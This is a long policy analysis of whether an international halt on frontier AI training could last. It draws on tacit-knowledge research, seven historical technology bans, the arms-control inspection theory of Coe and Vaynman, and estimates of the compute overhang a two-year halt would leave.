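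The most valuable unpublished know-how may be which experiments failed. Anyone can find hundreds of proposed improvements in the literature, but a company that has tried them at scale knows which ones to ignore. DeepSeek was unusual in describing two approaches that hadn't worked for R1. A small group without this information would have to repeat the failures, and under a halt it would have little compute for that.

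People take much of this knowledge with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI. All eight researchers who wrote the 2017 Transformer paper eventually left Google, and most of them founded companies. Departing employees may not take code or documents, but they remember which methods worked. California, where most of the leading American companies are based, does not enforce agreements that bar former employees from joining a competitor. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff from working for rivals for up to a year, which suggests that the company expects its secrets to lose much of their value in about that time.

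Companies' spending also suggests that individual researchers matter. In 2024 Google reportedly spent about $2.7 billion on a deal that licensed technology from the start-up Character.AI and brought back its co-founder Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer. That price would be hard to explain if papers held everything a top researcher knew. But part of it was probably for ideas Shazeer had yet to have, and a halt would interrupt those whether or not the old knowledge survived.

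DeepSeek managed with little of this movement. Zegart and Johnston (2025) of Stanford traced the careers of 201 people who co-wrote the company's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Those with American experience may have brought useful knowledge home, but DeepSeek did not need to recruit a team from OpenAI.

A halt could spread know-how further at first. If companies closed their frontier projects, thousands of skilled people would need work, and a country outside the agreement could hire them. Paying researchers to stay might be cheaper than trying to stop them from leaving. MIRI's draft treaty cites a precedent in the secret American program that employed German rocket engineers after the Second World War.

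### How many people can advance the frontier

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Its notes give a figure of about 5,000 technical staff, of whom hundreds are critical.

The estimate depends on who is included. Scher gets a figure in the thousands by counting only technical staff at frontier companies, and one in the tens of millions by including every software engineer and everyone at AI chip companies. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. These are all counts of jobs, and nobody has measured how many of the people in those jobs could improve a frontier model. A list of technical staff probably includes many who couldn't lead such work, and it leaves out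 academics and engineers who could learn to do it.

Scher guesses that if governments made the research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If 20,000 people work on frontier research today, the remaining effort would equal that of 200 to 2,000 of them. DeepSeek's R1 paper lists roughly 200 contributors, so even a very effective ban could leave enough people to staff another DeepSeek. But they would probably be scattered across many countries, afraid of arrest and short of chips, so they would achieve much less than a single team in one building.

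### Whether the skill would fade

Skill can begin to fade within a few years. When the United States suspended nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961, some senior designers left, and those who remained came to trust their computer models more. One of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". Later tests showed that designers had badly underestimated how aging affected certain weapons.

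Christopher Ford, a nuclear policy expert, similarly warns that countries that might disarm and later want their weapons back can find it "terribly hard to re-learn" weapons design after a long absence, in a passage in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, adds that lasting disarmament means taking apart a whole system, including its materials and institutions, and that losing tacit knowledge is only one part of this. By that reasoning, a halt in which laboratories kept their staff and equipment would also preserve most of the skill.

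AI researchers would probably lose very little skill in a halt of a year or two. After ten years, most of today's researchers would still be of working age, but they would be out of practice at running the largest clusters, and the hardware they knew would be obsolete. Much of what they know is also new. Reasoning models were about two years old in late 2026, so most of the people who train them learned how in less time than a weapons designer takes to become useful. Their successors could probably learn it about as quickly if they had the compute. Only a halt of several decades would outlast everyone with direct experience.

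Work that remained legal would also preserve related skills, much as civilian nuclear power preserves skills relevant to weapons. Under MIRI's draft, companies could keep running existing models, building specialized systems and, with official approval, training models of moderate size. Universities could presumably still teach the basics. People who learned in these ways would understand neural networks well but lack experience with frontier training runs.

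### AI systems that preserve skill

MacKenzie and Spinardi saw tacit knowledge as a major barrier to putting human expertise into a machine. When they wrote, the usual way to build an expert computer program was to have specialists state their rules, so the program lacked any skill they couldn't put into words. Language models learn without stated rules, from millions of examples of people's work and, in reinforcement learning, from their own trial and error, which is closer to how an apprentice learns.

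A coding agent, an AI system that can write and run programs by itself, already has many of the skills that a halt might otherwise erode. It can turn a paper into working code, start a small training run, read the error messages and try again. It can also explain each step to a beginner. Anyone can download models that do a good deal of this. Unlike a retired engineer, a stored model would be just as capable in twenty years, provided someone kept a machine that could run it.

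Such models would not preserve all of the know-how. Even frontier models did poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training technique. Open models have also been trained on few, if any, of the private logs in which companies record why their largest runs went wrong. The models that companies use internally may have learned more of this, which would make their weights even more valuable to a thief. Iraq's failure to build a bomb is also a warning, because the country bought advanced equipment and software but still lacked enough skilled people. An AI research project is less exposed to that shortage because much of the work is programming, which the models do well.

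In 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI thought that existing AI systems were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. But by June 2026, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect. Scher warned that AI systems that can do this research are harder to detect than human researchers, and proposed measures to stop them from spreading.

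Those measures would come too late for models people have already downloaded. A developer could try to leave the skill out of future releases, as Moonshot did with some of the hacking material in K3.1 Pro's training data. That would be much harder with AI research, because it draws on the same programming and mathematics that customers want models to learn.

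## What happened to earlier technology bans

Governments and scientists have banned other technologies when the knowledge behind them was already public. Seven of these bans are well documented. Germany secretly evaded a ban on rearmament after the First World War, and the Soviet Union evaded one on biological weapons. The nuclear powers abandoned a moratorium on weapons tests after three years, and the United States gave up most of its export controls on encryption. Biologists replaced a moratorium on certain genetic experiments with safety rules. The bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and gene-edited babies are still in place despite serious breaches.

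The relevant knowledge survived in all seven cases, so its survival can't explain why some bans lasted and others didn't. Demand and the chance of getting caught explain more. Another factor is breakout time, the arms-control term for how long a party needs to obtain the banned capability once it decides to break the rules.

### Bans that states evaded in secret

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited the German army to 100,000 men and barred Germany from having tanks, submarines, chemical weapons or an air force. Germany kept its engineers, its industrial companies and many experienced officers. The treaty let Allied inspectors go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, according to the text reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*. About 400 officers with 1,000 support staff made 33,381 inspections, according to *From Versailles to Baghdad* (2023),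 a history from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

Under the inspectors' supervision, Germany had destroyed 5.9 million rifles, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft by the spring of 1922. A five-month general inspection after the Ruhr crisis of 1923 found that Germany had complied with 95% of the terms. But the treaty had come into force late, so the inspectors never had a reliable count of what Germany started with. Some owners hid weapons, including 600 gun barrels at a single plant in Saxony, and the Allies resorted to paying informers up to 2.5% of the value of whatever they helped find.

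The German army moved much of its forbidden work to the Soviet Union, where the inspectors had no access. In War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind*, the historian Ian Johnson describes a flying school at Lipetsk, a tank school at Kazan and two sites for chemical weapons. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers lived at Lipetsk over the years, and all seven German aircraft makers sent prototypes there. Engineers at Kazan tested designs that led to most of the tanks Germany built for the Second World War. Because the army was developing a few prototypes instead of equipping large forces, it kept up with foreign technology at a fraction of what other countries spent.

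German engineers also got more out of what the Treaty of Versailles allowed. It capped armored ships at 10,000 tons but didn't limit their guns, and new construction methods let Germany build fast, heavily armed "pocket battleships". AI developers would respond to a compute limit in much the same way, by improving their algorithms. The French marshal Ferdinand Foch had also proposed controlling Germany's military budget, but the Allies left that out, and Germany spent heavily on research.

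The Allies found out about the Soviet bases and did nothing. The *Manchester Guardian* exposed the arrangement in December 1926, but by then Britain and France wanted better relations with Germany. The inspectors left at the end of January 1927 and concluded in their final report that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". Foch publicly announced that Germany had fully complied. Time's *Momentous Transition* reported at the time that this was untrue and that Foch knew it.

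The limits on the size of Germany's forces held for about fifteen years, until Hitler openly rearmed in the mid-1930s, but the limits on design work hardly held at all. Historians disagree about how much the secret work mattered. The University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance*, an account of Johnson's book, holds that Germany could not have built up its forces in only six years without it. UNIDIR considers the effect of the 1920s violations on German strength in the late 1930s debatable. It thinks historians have exaggerated the importance of the illegally trained troops, but it takes the weapons research more seriously. On either account, Germany needed years to turn prototypes into an army, and its neighbors could have used that time to respond.

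The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, had no inspectors. It bans making or storing microbes and toxins as weapons but allows work on vaccines and other defenses. Much of the same equipment serves both purposes, since a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

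The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program at about the time it signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes how the government hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. Estimates of the program's peak workforce reach about 60,000. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and American officials suspected a leak but couldn't prove it. Meselson and colleagues did not show until 1994, in *Science*, that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

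The best evidence about the whole program came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. A state had kept an enormous illegal project going for about twenty years. The project achieved less than one would expect from its size, for the organizational reasons that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives, but its survival shows that a secret shared by thousands of people doesn't always leak quickly. Unlike a covert frontier training run, however, the program didn't depend on scarce equipment.

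### Bans that governments gave up

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to begin talks on October 31, 1958, about a permanent nuclear test ban, and all three stopped testing within days of that date. They kept their bombs, laboratories and designers. Each country monitored the others' testing with its own instruments because they couldn't agree on a joint system.

An international conference of scientists estimated that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace the long argument that followed over how to tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The Americans at one stage wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and later thought 8 to 10 would be enough, but the Soviets would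 accept only two or three. Very small experiments were undetectable anyway, including a series that Los Alamos secretly ran from 1960, which released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT.

Khrushchev ended the nuclear testing moratorium during the Berlin crisis of 1961, under pressure from the Soviet military. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* recounts that he announced the decision at a Kremlin meeting in July, where the physicist Andrei Sakharov was the only person to object openly. Testing resumed on September 1. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle 1985), a history published by the US Department of Energy, counts 45 Soviet explosions in 65 days, including the largest in history, so the Soviet Union had evidently prepared carefully.

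The United States was much less ready because it had dismantled most of its testing infrastructure. It held an underground test within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962. Its more thorough compliance put it at a disadvantage when the moratorium ended, and a government considering a halt on AI would similarly worry about giving up its data centers. Tests were also more frequent than before the moratorium. The two superpowers exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, while all three countries together had held 231 atmospheric tests in the six years to 1958.

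In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which they could monitor from outside each other's territory. Underground testing remained legal. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but Burr and Montford conclude that it helped the superpowers develop weapons, because underground tests became routine. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

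American controls on encryption failed for a different reason, which was that the software was so easy to copy. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, US companies could sell strong encryption at home, but export rules treated it as a weapon, and companies could easily export only products with short keys, usually 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about 10¹² possibilities and a 128-bit key about 3 × 10³⁸. Academics had published the main ideas in the 1970s, and programmers anywhere could use them.

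In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated whether he had broken export rules, then dropped the case after three years. The rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages to rebuild the program legally. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

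Faster computers also made the permitted products insecure. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days, mostly on idle workstations. Three years later a civil-liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. American companies complained that they were losing foreign customers, and in January 2000 the government allowed exports of most strong encryption after a review.

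The controls had some effect before that. Determined users could get PGP, but many ordinary people abroad used browsers with deliberately weakened encryption for most of the decade. Commey's model predicts the same pattern for withholding an AI model, with casual users waiting longest. The weakened methods also stayed in web software long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using them.

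A 1979 court case shows how little time a government can gain by suppressing a text. The US government obtained an order to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. Six months later, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article. A builder would still have needed nuclear material, a working fission bomb and probably tests. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment similarly had a design but no weapon.

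### A moratorium that became a set of rules

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some worried that bacteria carrying the new combinations could escape and cause disease, perhaps even cancer. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

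There is no record of anyone breaking the moratorium, although the methods had been published, any well-equipped laboratory could have done the work within weeks, and nobody inspected the laboratories. The relevant scientists were few and mostly knew each other. They depended on public grants and wanted to publish, so an illicit experiment would have earned them little credit. They also expected the moratorium to be short.

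The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, around 140 scientists and others agreed to let most experiments go ahead under precautions that matched the risk. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

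Compliance got harder once commercial rewards seemed likely. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that publicly funded scientists have to agree on rules early, because it will be too late once companies dominate a field. Companies already dominate frontier AI, so by that standard it has been too late for an Asilomar-style moratorium for years.

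### Bans that survived a breach

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. After scientists found that the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited their production, and later amendments ended nearly all of it by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones. Chemical companies still knew how to make CFCs and could have made them with ordinary equipment.

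The CFC phase-out succeeded largely because companies could change products instead of giving up a whole business. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, earned only about 2% of its revenue from them and expected to sell the replacements. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid developing countries to convert their factories. Governments report their own production figures, but scientists also measure the gases in the air, so they would eventually detect a large breach.

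In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, although countries were reporting almost no production. Rigby and colleagues (2019) used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers had kept using CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well. They couldn't locate the rest because much of the world has no suitable monitoring station.

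Chinese authorities raided factories and tightened enforcement. Park and colleagues reported in 2021 that emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level by 2019. The breach had lasted about six years and, at its worst, added emissions equal to less than 5% of the global peak in the 1980s. The ban survived the breach because the violators were small businesses that the Chinese government had little reason to protect. Detection would have achieved less if the government had wanted the CFCs.

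Making a genetically edited baby takes even less equipment. CRISPR, a gene-editing method published in 2012, is cheap and available to any molecular biology laboratory, but a fertility clinic and willing parents have to take part. Changes to an embryo can pass to later generations. Many countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, and an international summit in 2015 called it irresponsible to attempt one before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. China had banned the practice in fertility clinics since 2003 but had set no criminal penalty.

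In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had begun recruiting couples in March 2017. Officials missed the project, partly because the team had forged its ethical approval. Several foreign scientists had known of He's plans and hadn't alerted the public. The news came out when *MIT Technology Review* found documents about the trial, just before He was due to speak at a conference.

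A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant gene-edited human embryos. Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited using such embryos to start a pregnancy and that none explicitly allowed it. He Jiankui confirmed a third birth from the same project, but by the end of 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed one from another team.

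The prison sentence probably deterred some imitators, but demand for embryo editing was already weak because most couples who want to avoid passing on a disease can have their embryos screened instead. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing, so the ban may soon be harder to uphold than it was against one ambitious scientist.

### What separates the bans that lasted

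The table compares conditions that could affect how long a ban holds. The demand entries and most of the breakout times are rough judgments.

| Ban | Physical bottleneck | Visibility of a breach | Demand | Substitutes | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | Factories, materials, trained soldiers | High for large forces, low for prototypes abroad | Very high | Few | About 6 years to build a major army |
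| Nuclear tests | Bombs and test sites | High in the atmosphere, low for small underground tests | High | Computer models, tiny experiments | 2 weeks to 8 months |
| Soviet biological weapons | Weak, since medicine uses similar equipment | Very low | High in the Soviet military | Nuclear and chemical weapons | None, because work never stopped |
| Recombinant DNA | Very weak | Low until someone published | High among researchers | Safer experiments | Weeks |
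| Encryption exports | None | Low | High and rising | Foreign products | Minutes, to copy a program |
| CFCs | Chemical plants and ingredients | High, but with a delay of years | Moderate | Good for most uses | Probably months |
| Heritable genome editing | Fertility clinics and willing parents | Low until someone announced it | Low so far | Embryo screening | Under 2 years |

The bans on CFCs and genome editing have lasted longest without major evasion, and in both cases most people who might have broken the ban had an acceptable alternative. High visibility alone wasn't enough to make a ban last. The whole world knew about the Soviet nuclear tests of 1961 almost at once, and the Allies knew about the German bases in Russia by 1926, but the governments that learned of these breaches were unwilling or unable to stop them.

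Physical bottlenecks mainly delayed breakout. Germany could not hide an army, and it needed years to build one. Encryption had no such bottleneck, so determined users could get around the rules almost immediately. Frontier training falls between these cases. At the speed assumed earlier, a company that still had 500,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about two months, which is about as fast as breakout was for nuclear tests. It would take much longer if the halt had removed the chips.

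Demand is the most worrying point of comparison for a halt on AI. Companies, armies and consumers all want more capable systems, and existing models only partly substitute for them. None of the bans above held for long against demand that strong, except where the banned item was too big to hide, and even there the ban lasted only until the Allies stopped enforcing the treaty.

### Why rivals rarely agree to inspections

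Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections meant to catch secret cheating often endanger the country being inspected. An inspector who checks that a base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Rivals can therefore make a deal only if some level of inspection would catch cheating without exposing the inspected country to attack.

The political scientists set this out in a formal model. Suppose a country spends k on secretly building a banned weapon for a short period, perhaps a month. It succeeds with probability λ and gains G. If it fails, its rival notices the attempt with probability τ. Either success or detection ends the agreement, which costs the country the rewards of complying, worth at most S. Leaving out a small adjustment for the delay, an agreement can keep the country honest only if

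[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. With invented values of 1 for k, 10 for S and 50 for G, a 10% chance of success requires at least a 33% chance of detection. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the required chance of detection rises to 88%. Inspection therefore has to be much more intrusive when breakout times are short.

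In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except whether a country was cheating, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon was, because they could raise the level of inspection until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

Coe and Vaynman use the need for inspections to explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or aircraft. Anyone could see a battleship under construction, and it took years to finish, so spies and newspapers were enough to monitor compliance. Civilian factories could switch quickly to warplanes, so inspectors would have had to visit many of them. Britain refused inspections, partly because its stocks of war material were so low that it feared they would reveal what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Khrushchev gave a similar reason in his memoirs for keeping test-ban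 inspectors out, writing that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

Better inspection methods can sometimes make it possible to verify a ban without exposing secrets. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban intermediate-range missiles, which were small enough to move on trucks. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their most secret factories. The two sides settled on limited access and signed the treaty in 1987. Inspectors used a sensor outside a missile plant that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

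The theory fits some of the seven cases better than others. Versailles could impose intrusive inspections that free countries refuse because Germany had lost a war. Coe and Vaynman count those inspections as effective, citing British and French officials who thought so. That is hard to reconcile with the inspectors' own final report, unless we distinguish large forces inside Germany, which the inspectors controlled well, from research in Russia, which they could not reach.

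The biological weapons treaty doesn't fit the theory well. Cheating was easy and there were no inspections, so under the model there should have been no deal. But the United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, believing that it didn't need them, so it lost little by signing. Governments will apparently sign an unenforceable ban on something they don't want, but probably few of them see frontier AI that way.

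A data center for frontier training resembles a battleship, since it is large, slow to build and easy to spot from outside. The work inside is more like aircraft production, because the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. An inspector checking how the chips were being used might see valuable weights or military projects. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could inspect and report only whether a country was complying, but each side would have to believe the inspectors weren't working for the other.

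### Technologies held back without a treaty

Famous bans may give too gloomy a picture, because people also hold back from technologies without any dramatic agreement. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns seem to have slowed a great deal, including nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. For example, US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Grace concludes that slowing a technology out of caution is common, and that economic pressure is weaker than people assume.

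The research group AI Impacts, where Grace works, has looked for what it calls resisted technological temptations. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mainly have fallen on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that it has investigated:

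- Geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention in the climate, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has blocked the experiments that would have to come first.
- Nuclear power could have been worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and saved 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, in countries that gave it up. Local protests grew into national movements, helped by accidents elsewhere.
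- Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers might have saved 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ethics boards are more likely to take the blame for harm in a trial they approve than for deaths caused by delay.

These cases are good evidence against the claim that people always build whatever is profitable. The geoengineering case also suggests that stopping experiments can hold back a technology whose basic idea is public. But the cases are weaker evidence about a race between rivals. The benefits of geoengineering would be spread over the whole world, so each country would gain only a share of them. Countries without nuclear power could burn gas or coal, and a company running a slower vaccine trial doesn't usually fear that a competitor's vaccine will threaten national security.

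Grace also warns against treating a temporary delay as worthless. The test moratorium failed, but it stopped almost all nuclear explosions by the three powers for nearly three years. The limits on Germany's army lasted about five times as long. People who want a halt on AI to buy time for safety research could reasonably count either as a partial success.

These conclusions rest on only seven cases, which historians and campaigners remember because something interesting happened. The record omits treaty violations that nobody discovered, so detection may look more likely than it was. Successful restraint is also easy to overlook, since few people write about weapons that were never built. Nobody can know how quickly the technologies would have spread without the bans. With so few cases and at least five conditions that differ between them, we can't tell how much each condition contributed.

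AI also combines properties that past technologies had separately. The encryption case is the better guide to what would happen to published weights, and the naval treaties to controlling large training runs. AI models can increasingly do part of the research needed to get around a ban on AI, which none of the seven banned technologies could do for its own ban.

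## Compute overhang during and after a halt

After the nuclear test moratorium ended in 1961, the superpowers tested more often than they had before it. AI developers could likewise make up for lost time after a halt. If companies kept buying chips while a law prevented larger training runs, they would have a surplus of unused computing power, or compute overhang, when the law ended.

During the halt, chipmakers keep improving their chips and data centers keep installing them. The largest legal training run stays the same size, so the gap between what developers may train and what they could train grows every month. When the halt ends, developers can use all the extra chips at once. Capability could then jump, without intermediate models for researchers to study and everyone else to get used to.

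Scott Alexander made a well-known version of this argument in *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 Astral Codex Ten post summarizing an online debate. He was writing about a six-month pause, which he thought would slow algorithmic progress very slightly and hardware progress not at all. He thought gradual progress was safer because developers can find and fix problems in fairly simple systems before they build powerful ones. He therefore thought a pause would do harm if it only replaced gradual progress with sudden progress.

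Matthew Barnett, a participant in the debate (not the MIRI researcher who audited past innovations), thought the overhang could also make a pause last much longer than planned. A government that foresaw the jump might be afraid to lift the restrictions, and the jump would grow the longer it waited. It might keep extending the pause or lift it only very slowly. He put the chance of open-ended legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at 10% to 50%. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thought an indefinite pause would either collapse and release the overhang or require ever harsher international pressure.

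An overhang could make a halt more or less durable, because it gives governments a reason to keep the law but also increases the reward for being first to break it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included the problem in a 2026 list of ways a pause could backfire. In his most extreme case, the pause holds until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, and after that nobody can control them.

### Algorithms that accumulate unused

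Bostrom's warning covers algorithms as well as chips, but developers can often use a better algorithm during the halt, in a training run below the legal limit, while they can't combine their extra chips into a larger run until the halt ends. Using better algorithms raises capability during the halt, which makes the halt less effective but the jump afterward smaller. Unused algorithms accumulate mainly if the law forbids even small training runs, or if an improvement helps only at large scale, as the Transformer did.

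*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* suggests that unused software improvements could have the greatest effect on how fast AI advances after a pause, greater than that of unused chips, because the stock of them is large and developers can use it up quickly. In the model, reducing one kind of overhang also increases others. The rapid advance begins at a fixed level of capability, so developers with fewer chips need better software to reach it. Some of the model's parameters are arbitrary, and it isn't meant to make predictions. But a limit on chip production wouldn't stop people from thinking of better methods.

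### A two-year halt in numbers

Suppose a halt lasts two years, and the largest training run would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, or 25-fold in total. If the world's stock of AI chips still grows 2.3-fold a year, it will be about five times as large when the halt ends. A developer with the same share of the chips as before could then immediately carry out a run about five times as large as its last one. That run would still be about a fifth of the size it would have reached without the halt.

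Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave the fivefold rate in November 2026. Epoch AI puts the 90% interval at four to six, so the missed growth could be 16- to 36-fold.

The figure of 2.3 for chips is probably too low. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, capacity would grow 6.8-fold during the halt. If it tripled each year, it would grow ninefold.

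Training compute has grown faster than the chip stock partly because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI found that they had lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expected them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. The largest developers have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips, which can't continue indefinitely either. Without a halt, growth in training compute might therefore have slowed to the growth rate of the chip stock. In that case, developers would have missed only 6.8-fold growth and could make up all of it at once.

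A halt would probably reduce investment in chips, though. If the stock grew 2.6-fold last year, the chips added during that year make up about 62% of it. According to Epoch AI, each dollar buys about 1.49 times as much chip performance as a year earlier. If yearly spending during the halt is s times what it was in the year before, the stock after two years is

k = 1 + 0.62 × s × (1.49 + 1.49²)

times its starting size. If training compute jumps by this factor and then grows fivefold a year again, the halt has delayed it by 2 − ln k / ln 5 years.

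| Chip purchases during the halt | Growth in the chip stock | Lasting delay to training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Stock triples every year | 9-fold | 8 months |
| Stock grows 2.6-fold a year | 6.8-fold | 10 months |
| Stock grows 2.3-fold a year | 5.3-fold | 12 months |
| Spending stays flat | 3.3-fold | 15 months |
| Spending falls by half | 2.1-fold | 18 months |
| Spending falls by 90% | 1.2-fold | 22 months |
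| Nobody buys new chips | None | 24 months |

Even in the table's worst case, the halt delays training compute by eight months. The table doesn't account for chips wearing out, and its figures are based on chips improving at the same rate even when fewer people buy them. Both simplifications make the overhang look larger than it would be.

On the other hand, a developer in a hurry could use a larger share of its chips for training. It could take them from experiments, which used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, or from serving customers. Most of the overhang would be chips that ran existing models for customers during the halt, and the company would lose revenue by switching them to training.

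### Whether companies would keep buying chips

How much spending on AI chips would fall during a halt depends on why companies buy them. Most of the world's AI chips don't train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world total at the end of 2025, including what they used to serve customers. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image generators and other uses that a halt on frontier training would not restrict.

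Demand for existing language models could also keep growing. Reed summarizes a podcast interview whose guest describes a "product overhang", in which people could spend years learning to use today's models better even if nobody trained new ones. That is a reason not to fear an economic collapse during a halt, but it would also give companies a reason to keep buying chips.

However, some of today's investment is a bet on much better models. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, and warned that rapid growth might not continue after that. If investors expected the halt to last, they would probably spend less. Spending seems more likely to stay flat or fall moderately than to keep growing or collapse. In that case, a two-year halt would cause a lasting delay of between 15 and 18 months.

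In a short halt, projects already under way could matter more than new investment. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Many sites under construction when a halt began would therefore open before it ended. The largest known data center has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If a two-year halt began now and construction continued, a single company could end the halt with a site that has more than twice the capacity of the largest known today.

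A government could prevent an overhang by halting chip production and new data centers along with training. Destroying existing chips would go further. But a production halt would affect every buyer of AI chips, including hospitals and companies with no interest in frontier training, so it would face more opposition than a rule for a handful of developers. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a tax or other measure that made computing power permanently more expensive would slow progress without creating an overhang.

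### Whether developers could catch up

A larger stock of chips doesn't guarantee a proportionate jump in capability. AI Impacts divides the problem into four questions:

- Would a developer that stopped doing larger training runs resume at its old rate of progress, or catch up with where it would have been?
- Would the limit end suddenly, through repeal or evasion, or would the government lift it gradually?
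- How does progress in AI affect later progress in AI?
- How much worse is a delayed but rapid advance than a steady one?

A two-year pause would have no lasting effect on capability if developers fully caught up afterwards, and would set them back the full two years if they resumed at the old rate. AI Impacts expects something in between. If GPT-4 would have been much weaker had someone trained it with the same amount of compute in 2018, then developers need the knowledge they gain between large runs, and extra chips can't fully replace it.

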